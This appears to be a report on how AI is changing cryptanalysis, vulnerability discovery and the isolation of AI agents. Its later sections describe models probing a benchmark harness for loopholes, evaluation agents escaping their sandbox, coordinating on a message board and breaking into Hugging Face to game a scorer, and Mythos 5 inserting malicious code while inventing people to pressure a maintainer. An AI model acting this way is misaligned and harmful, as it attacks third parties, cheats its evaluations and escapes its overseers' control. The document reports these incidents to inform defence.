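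Surviving this process is good evidence that a design has no weakness experts can find. Suppose 20 of 100 designs have such a weakness and the experts catch 18 of them. Only 2 of the 82 survivors are weak. If instead no human can find the 20 weaknesses, the experts catch none, and 20 of the 100 survivors are weak, the same proportion as before the review. Defenders can't tell which case they are in from the experts' failure to break a design alone.

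Failed attacks by strong AI systems would be better evidence that encryption is secure. Xinhua (2026) reports in *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* that a group of 21 cryptographers called CIRG has urged AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which encryption systems withstood them, and how much computing power they used on each. Researchers would have to repeat the attacks with every new generation of models.

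### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one. Its secret key is a set of short arrows in a square grid with hundreds of dimensions. The public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, and an attacker has to work out the arrows from these.

In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could roughly halve the key's strength in bits. Nobody knew of one until Claude Mythos Preview found it. Straznickas and Weis explain the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Its slowest step is a search that takes about 2^(0.292 × d) operations in d dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, the symmetry reduces d from 211 to 129, which cuts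 the number of operations in that step from about 2^62 to 2^38.

Anthropic's announcement instead gives the work originally needed to break HAWK-256 as 2^64, which would mean the attack reduces it by a factor of about 67 million. The paper's figures imply a factor of about 17 million. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each in a few hours on one server.

The larger versions, meant for real use, are much harder to break. The attack lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, which would take a computer doing 10^18 operations a second about ten million years. But a less cautious estimate in the same paper is about 2^81 operations, which the same computer could finish in under a month if it had enough fast memory.

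HAWK had been through two years of expert review in NIST's competition when Anthropic published the attack. Its designers withdrew it the next day, and no deployed system used it. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. The reviewers therefore probably missed the attack because nobody had searched thoroughly enough, not because the mathematics was beyond them. Finding it cost about $100,000 in Claude usage. An attacker no cleverer than the reviewers could have found it by trying many more combinations of known ideas.

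### Seven rounds of AES

Researchers study versions of AES-128 with fewer than its ten rounds to see how close attacks are getting. The best earlier attack of its kind on seven rounds dates from 2013 and requires the attacker to guess nine bytes of the key. Nasr and Carlini describe a new attack, in which Claude found a calculation that gives the same result whatever one of those bytes is. The attacker therefore doesn't have to try that byte's 256 possible values, and further shortcuts make the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

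The gain is smaller if you count everything the attacker needs. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that collecting the 2^105 encrypted messages the attack needs still takes longer than the calculation. A version that balances the two has a complexity of 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack, about a 6.5-fold improvement.

The attack doesn't affect any deployed system, because it doesn't work on all ten rounds. Before Claude's result, the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds took roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^99 operations, so each additional round makes an attack far harder.

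At first Claude made little effort to find an attack. It ended its early runs by saying there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for new ideas. People may give up on a famous cipher for the same reason, which would make the absence of known attacks weaker evidence that the cipher is secure than it seems.

### Faster attacks and collapsed problems

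An attack can be much faster than earlier ones and still leave the problem hard. If the attack on an n-bit key takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n, the defender can restore the original security by doubling the key length. But if it takes n³ steps, doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits only raises the number of steps from about 2 million to about 17 million, and no practical key length would be safe.

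The HAWK attack is of the milder kind. A month earlier, four other researchers had proposed an attack that would have been a collapse if four unproved guesses held. It relied on repeated trials, so it was practical only if the number of trials grew slowly with the size of the key. Saarinen spent two days testing this with AI models. When he doubled the size from 8 to 16, a quantity that largely determines the number of trials rose about 360-fold, far too fast for the attack to work as its inventors had hoped. AI can therefore also keep defenders from abandoning a system over a false alarm.

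The factoring record of September 2026 involved no collapse either. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. Before that month, the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. The AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. The best published method for factoring a large number N takes very roughly

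exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps.

By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes more than 30 billion times as much. Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, so old equipment that still uses them is at risk. The record doesn't make it feasible to break 2048-bit keys, the usual size today.

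Computer scientists had also long assumed that two well-known problems could not be solved substantially faster than by the standard methods. The first, *3SUM*, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which takes about n² steps for n numbers by the standard method. The second, *all-pairs shortest paths* (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model.

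The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, so the discovery makes almost no practical difference. No widely used encryption relies on either assumption. Still, decades of failure had convinced many experts of two precise statements that turned out to be false.

### Weaknesses in encryption people use now

AI has also found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that researchers at each company had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models over the preceding months. The companies told the US government and are withholding the details. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

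Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing on the discovery. Prince advised people to assume it affects anything that uses RSA or *elliptic curves*, another common basis for public-key encryption. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a narrower New York Times account, in which the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography.

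Outsiders can't yet tell whether the weakness only makes attacks faster or breaks the encryption completely. The Times also reported that Anthropic had known of it since at least October. If so, anyone else with an equally capable model may have had a month or more to exploit it before defenders learned of it.

The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. On November 30, Anthropic had released four papers about the mathematics behind two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of this kind of encryption. So a better mathematician can strengthen the case for a security assumption as well as weaken it.

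Cryptographers disagree about how worried to be. Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the failed attack on HAWK, wrote that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, the work of breaking ciphers. Ling thinks that in the worst case, AI will break every system people have designed.

The cryptographer Matthew Green was more hopeful after the HAWK result. He argues that there could hardly be a better time for a powerful new way to test ciphers in public, because the world is already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, and researchers can find flaws in the replacements before everyone depends on them. Green worries less about ciphers like AES, which designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle. Public-key encryption needs a tidy mathematical structure, which might contain a shortcut for attackers, and people have found only a handful of structures that seem to work.

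The December announcement fits Green's view so far, since the replacements appear to have survived. But his optimism depends on AI not breaking all the remaining structures, and few people have studied the newest ones for long.

### Ciphers that few people have studied

CryptanalysisBench measures how well AI models break ciphers. In each of its 191 tasks, a model receives the source code of a real cipher or similar design and must write a program that breaks it, for instance by recovering a secret key. Software then tests the program against fresh secrets.

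The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 of the 49 designs with known practical attacks. The other 142 designs had no published practical attack. Mythos 5 broke 36% of these in their most weakened form but 9% at full strength. All five models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so their developers' current internal models may do better.

Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength. Ten had programming errors, two had gaps in their specifications, and two had design flaws. One of the two with design flaws is SpoC, a cipher for small devices. When asked to encrypt an empty message, one version skips a scrambling step at the start, and two requests then reveal enough for an attacker to work backwards to the key. The other is KINDI, whose designers had published a security proof with an error in one step. Neither became a NIST standard, and these results affect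 no known deployed system.

Even a standard cipher may have received little scrutiny. LEA, an international standard for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Claude found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken, but it has lost much of its apparent security margin.

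*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that people should worry less about HAWK and AES than about secret ciphers in industrial equipment and methods that companies invented themselves. Many of these may be unbroken only because nobody skilled has examined them, and attackers can now examine them cheaply.

In *AI grinding*, Olejnik illustrates how little expertise in cryptography it takes to break a scheme with AI. He has a doctorate in computer science, not cryptography, but he used AI to find a fatal flaw in a newly published encryption scheme on the day he began examining it. He and a mathematician also broke a *commitment scheme*, the digital equivalent of sealing a message in an envelope so that you can't change it later. Its rules allowed the sender to multiply both sides of the equation used to check the message by zero. The equation then becomes 0 = 0, so the sender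 can claim to have sealed any message.

### Margins, replacements and combinations

The simplest protection is a wide security margin. AES's extra rounds kept it secure despite Claude's improved attack, and a 256-bit key has 2^128 times as many possibilities as a 128-bit one. Extra rounds and longer keys make encryption somewhat slower, and neither helps much if someone finds an easy way to solve the underlying mathematical problem.

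Organisations can also prepare to replace an encryption method quickly, which security engineers call *crypto-agility*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. Most organisations would take years to change, and some devices cannot receive updates.

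Replacing an old cryptographic method protects signatures better than secrets. Once everybody stops accepting signatures made with the old method, forging them is useless. But an attacker who recorded encrypted messages before the replacement can still read them after breaking the old method, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose.

A third defence is to combine methods that rely on different problems. Two computers can agree on one secret using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then mix both into the key that encrypts their messages. Several web browsers already do this. An attacker has to break both methods to get the key, so the connection should stay private even if someone breaks the elliptic-curve method.

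Suppose each method has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if there is a 10% chance that somebody builds an AI good enough to break both, and otherwise neither fails, combining them doesn't help. The real chance that both fail is probably between 1% and 10%, because the problems differ but the same AI would attack both.

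### A cipher that needs no assumption

Some methods are secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and perfect mathematical ability. The best known is the *one-time pad*, which you can work by hand. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and add a random key letter to each letter of the message, subtracting 26 if the total passes 25:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
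| Message | H (7) | O (14) | L (11) | D (3) |
| Key | X (23) | M (12) | C (2) | K (10) |
| Encrypted | E (4) | A (0) | N (13) | N (13) |

The receiver subtracts the same key and reads HOLD. An attacker who sees EANN can try all 456,976 possible keys, but this produces every possible four-letter message exactly once. For example, the key XMCK gives HOLD and ZSWJ gives FIRE. Since all keys were equally likely, the attacker learns only the length of the message, no matter how good they are at mathematics.

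Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, and you can't reuse any part of it. If you encrypt two messages with the same key, an attacker can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages.

A terabyte of data therefore needs a terabyte of random key, whereas AES-128 needs 16 bytes. Both sides also have to get the key in advance, perhaps by courier. That is impractical for shopping on a website you have never visited, but it could work for a few important links. A one-terabyte drive holds enough key to send 100 megabytes a day for 27 years. Overseers could easily use this method to protect the short commands that pause or shut down an AI system.

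They would need more than secrecy, though. An attacker who guesses that the message is HOLD can change EANN to CUTO without knowing the key, and the receiver will read FIRE. To prevent this, the sender can add a tag that only somebody with the key can calculate. Treat the message as a number m smaller than some prime p, choose two secret random numbers a and b below p, and send

tag = a × m + b, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.

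An attacker who sees one message and its tag still finds every value of a equally likely, so a forged tag for a different message has a 1 in p chance of being right. If p is a 128-bit prime, that chance is less than 1 in 10^38. The sender needs new values of a and b for each message.

Public-key encryption can't offer this kind of security, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every private key until one matched the public key. Strangers who want to communicate over the internet will therefore continue to depend on hardness assumptions.

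A perfect cipher doesn't protect data if an attacker can steal the key. In CryptanalysisBench, most models that faced full-strength ciphers they couldn't break spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the software that ran the test. For example, they tried odd spellings of forbidden requests, and GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of automated sessions at a time. The test's designers had kept the keys in a separate container, and the attempts failed. Many real systems keep their keys on the same machine as software that attackers can reach.

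## Software flaws found faster than they are fixed

Attackers often get around strong encryption through flaws in the software that uses it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets people do something the software should prevent, such as reading someone else's files. Formal proofs can rule out some vulnerabilities, but most software has none, so its defenders have to find and repair flaws before attackers use them. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but repairing them still depends largely on people.

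### From discovery to installation

A flaw in open-source software usually goes through five stages:

1. A researcher or AI system finds code that looks wrong.
2. Somebody confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. They report it privately to the software's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers.
4. The maintainers write a fix, test it and release a new version.
5. Everybody who uses the software installs that version.

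In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results. These are the counts for the year to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
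| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only a sixth of all the findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so the maintainers have to check whether those flaws are real.

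Maintainers had released fixes for 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the same page. Even so, the number of reported flaws without a fix has tripled since then, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Some of the reports were only days old, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, so more fixes will probably follow.

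VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a less flattering count. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The two counts differ because VulnCheck included only ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck complains that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 fixes in that time. Most of the reported flaws remain unfixed on either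 count.

### Why repair is slow

Maintainers can't rely on an AI system's judgment of which flaws are urgent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, according to VulnCheck. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Since October 26, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because it receives so many. That saves the maintainers work, but attackers can read those reports too.

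More careful checking may help maintainers fix more of the reported flaws. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service that checks every finding and sends maintainers a reproducible demonstration. It says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight flaws per project, about the same as Anthropic's average, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But KIberblick's sample is small, and its projects may have been easier to repair.

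AI can also write fixes, but it is less successful at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. They often added code that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

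Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than those six. But a fix is harder to check than a flaw. A crash confirms a flaw immediately, while no single test confirms that a fix blocks every way to trigger the flaw and breaks nothing else, so an engineer who knows the program still has to review the fix.

### After the fix comes out

Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The developers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Updating promptly would not have protected users, because the update wasn't available yet.

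Attackers took an average of 72 hours to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to a security company's figures in Carrier Management (2026). A business that installs updates once a week waits three and a half days on average to install one, so attackers would often exploit the flaw first.

Many owners wait far longer to install updates. In September 2026, decoy computers that record attacks were still picking up attempts to use flaws from 2017 and 2018, according to data on the website Zero Day Clock. Firefox can update itself, but a factory may have to stop production to update a machine, and some manufacturers no longer provide updates.

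### Are AI systems superhuman at finding flaws?

To break in through an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it and then develop an *exploit*, a program or input that takes advantage of it. The research organisation Epoch AI examined these skills separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single score. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

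The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free usage, so they may have found more flaws just because they searched more.

Epoch AI also collected comparisons with human experts. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, but only one was real, and it was minor.

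Later models are much better at attacking whole networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, poorly defended company. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in, so the successful models found routes that its designers hadn't intended.

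The AI Security Institute also measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Outside a simulation, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company in hours, where a person would probably have needed weeks.

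AI systems are therefore superhuman at searching large amounts of code quickly. There is less evidence that they find flaws the best human researchers would miss even with unlimited time, and much of that evidence concerns a model from April. Defenders should still plan for a superhuman attacker, because an attacker can find a flaw before they do through speed alone.

### What the tests leave out

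Models now score so high on many hacking benchmarks that the benchmarks can barely measure further improvement. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) gave 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger crashes using descriptions of known flaws. By June, Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that a better model could hardly score any higher. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company whose agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. In June there was also no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

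The AI Security Institute's spring tests had no active defenders. The institute wanted to add monitoring, as well as software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour and people who respond during an attack. Without defenders, a model can try one approach after another, while a real intruder might lose access after the first failure. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results measure what a model can do for somebody who has removed them. Ordinary customers would find it harder to get the same help.

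### 100,000 vulnerabilities

Software companies and researchers list vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by November 13, 2026. Another count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searches.

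Some of the increase in recorded flaws comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that two large contributors expanded their work and added old flaws. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now create entries.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that VulnCheck says has been stable. If the total doubles while the share stays the same, attackers are using twice as many flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. That is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Help Net Security had reported in June that the number needing urgent attention was flat. These lists use different criteria (VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws for 2025), so years are comparable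 only within one list.

More than 300 new vulnerabilities appear each day, too many for any company to study them all. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritizing them by whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much damage a break-in would do. The first test may become less useful if AI lets attackers exploit flaws that nobody has used before.

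### A simple model of attack and defence

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. The defender fixes 90% of them, and an attacker finds 100 at random. On average,

flaws that still work = 100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has found 100 of them. If the defender fixes 99% of the flaws without knowing which ones the attacker has found, ten remain, and on average the attacker has found one of those. An attacker may need only one, and the chance that the attacker has found at least one of the ten is about 65%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the defender would have to fix all but one of the 1,000.

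If AI lets the attacker find more flaws, the defender has to fix a larger share to keep up. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds them all, the attacker still has ten that work after the defender has fixed 99%.

The answer also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. In each of these cases the defender has fixed 900 and the attacker has found 100:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Number that still work |
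|---|---|
| A random selection | About 10 |
| Only flaws the defender has fixed | 0 |
| Half flaws the defender has fixed, half a random selection | About 5 |
| Only flaws the defender has missed | 100 |

A system's security depends on how many of the flaws that attackers can find remain unfixed. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If the attacker's model is better, it may find, say, 50 flaws that the defender's tools can't find, and the attacker can exploit all of them however thoroughly the defender fixes the rest.

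Nobody has measured well how often different searchers find the same flaws. It does sometimes happen, since Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had entered twice, so the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates are not evidence of overlap with other searchers, although VulnCheck cites them as a sign of it.

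### When the defender searches first

Now suppose that both sides will find the same 100 flaws, and that the defender can fix five a day. One flaw that attackers can use for one day counts as one *flaw-day*. If both sides find all the flaws on the same day, the defender needs 20 days to fix them, and the total exposure is

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 flaw-days.

If the defender starts ten days before the attacker, the total falls to 275. This head start is half the time needed for repairs, but it removes about three-quarters of the exposure because fewer flaws remain and each remains for less time. A 20-day head start removes all of the exposure.

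This assumes that users install each fix immediately. If they take 30 days, and attackers can work out each flaw from the published fix, the exposure is at least 100 × 30 = 3,000 flaw-days. Installing fixes faster can lower that minimum, unlike searching for flaws earlier.

Fixes can also introduce new flaws. If one fix in 20 does so, a defender who fixes 900 of a program's 1,000 flaws adds 45 new ones, and the program still has 145.

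### The case that defenders gain

Software companies can search for flaws first, because they have the code before anyone else. A flaw that a developer removes before release never reaches a customer, so nobody has to install a fix and attackers have no published fix to study. In the model, searching before release gives the developer enough of a head start to remove all exposure from the flaws it can find.

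AI developers can extend the head start by giving defenders early access to their models, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Companies can fix their own products without reporting each flaw publicly, so the ledger probably understates what early access has achieved. In October, Anthropic reorganised its programmes into three levels of access to let in more defenders, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck.

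Repeated searching may also use up the flaws that a given model can find. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, which may be why Mythos Preview found so little in curl. A stronger model might find more, but each round of searching should leave fewer flaws for attackers with weaker models.

Attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities by July, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. VulnCheck counted two exploited flaws among the 442 entries in the public catalogue that credit Anthropic. But this low rate doesn't prove that early repair is working. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that criminals haven't needed new flaws because so many systems still have old ones.

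### The case that attackers gain

The head start from early access doesn't last long. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the AI Security Institute had put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the autumn, does about as well on three newer cyber ranges as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June.

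Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. With open-weight models six to seven months behind, attackers could expect to have one comparable to Mythos Preview by October or November. On November 2, 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unfixed. Some of those reports were recent, but many open-source projects needed longer than that lag to fix their flaws.

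Cheap attacks also endanger systems that used to be too obscure to be worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues argue that because skilled people were scarce, attackers had to focus on valuable targets or use generic attacks on everyone else. AI agents can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets, and the attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. If an attempt costs $2 and a successful break-in is worth $1,000, the attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in 500 succeeds. The owners of small, neglected systems are also the least likely to have early access to a strong model or staff to install its fixes.

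A wave of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in October 2026, including one in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But he also thought the strain on responders looked like a sign that the system was working, as more of them joined the effort to repair the internet.

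Defenders seem likely to gain where one company writes the software, searches it for flaws before release and can update every copy automatically, and attackers where volunteers maintain the code or customers install updates late. The outlook is worst for equipment whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it, because finding its flaws early doesn't help if nobody will write the fixes.

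## Isolating a system that can attack

Defenders who can't repair every flaw can still try to keep an attacker away from the flawed machines. *Isolation* means running a system where it can reach only what its overseers allow. AI developers usually do this with sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The containment theorem doesn't rule out isolation, because the theorem is about predicting what a program will do.

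### What isolation assumes and what it costs

Isolation works only if the barrier has no flaw that the system can find. Every service the system can reach from inside the sandbox is part of that barrier, even if it was installed for another purpose, so checking only the sandbox itself leaves part of the barrier unchecked.

Someone also has to monitor the sandbox, because an unmonitored one has to withstand attacks indefinitely. Manufacturers rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, since the owner expects a guard to arrive before the safe gives way.

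Repeated attempts make isolation harder. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out in each test run. Over 1,200 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If the agents can share discoveries, one success may be enough for all of them.

A perfectly isolated system would be useless, since nobody could read its answers. Each permission that overseers grant makes the system more useful but also gives them more to defend. A programming agent needs software packages, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an internal service that supplied them. An agent meant to act like a human hacker needs internet access to imitate one realistically.

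### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI intended each agent, a separate running copy of a model, to work offline and not to communicate with agents on other tasks.

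OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. Its monitors, which read a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out as it works), weren't running on this test either. The sandbox was the only safeguard left, and it failed. The agents found previously unknown flaws, set up a shared message board and reached the internet.

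Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

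Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheating. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

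OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and began repairs |
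| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to their role in the break-in |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. Its overseers had no live monitoring of the test, but they did have warnings. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, and nobody had set clear rules for when to stop a test.

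Even afterwards, the investigators had more material than people could read. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages, which would take one person 24 eight-hour days to read at ten seconds each, and the messages were only part of the record. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI used AI monitors to search millions of earlier runs for similar behaviour. This is much faster than human review, but it can miss misconduct that nobody has taught the monitors to recognise.

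### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so the failure did not involve a sandbox escape.

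In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another target, who suspected the code, was protected by opening it in a secure, isolated environment.

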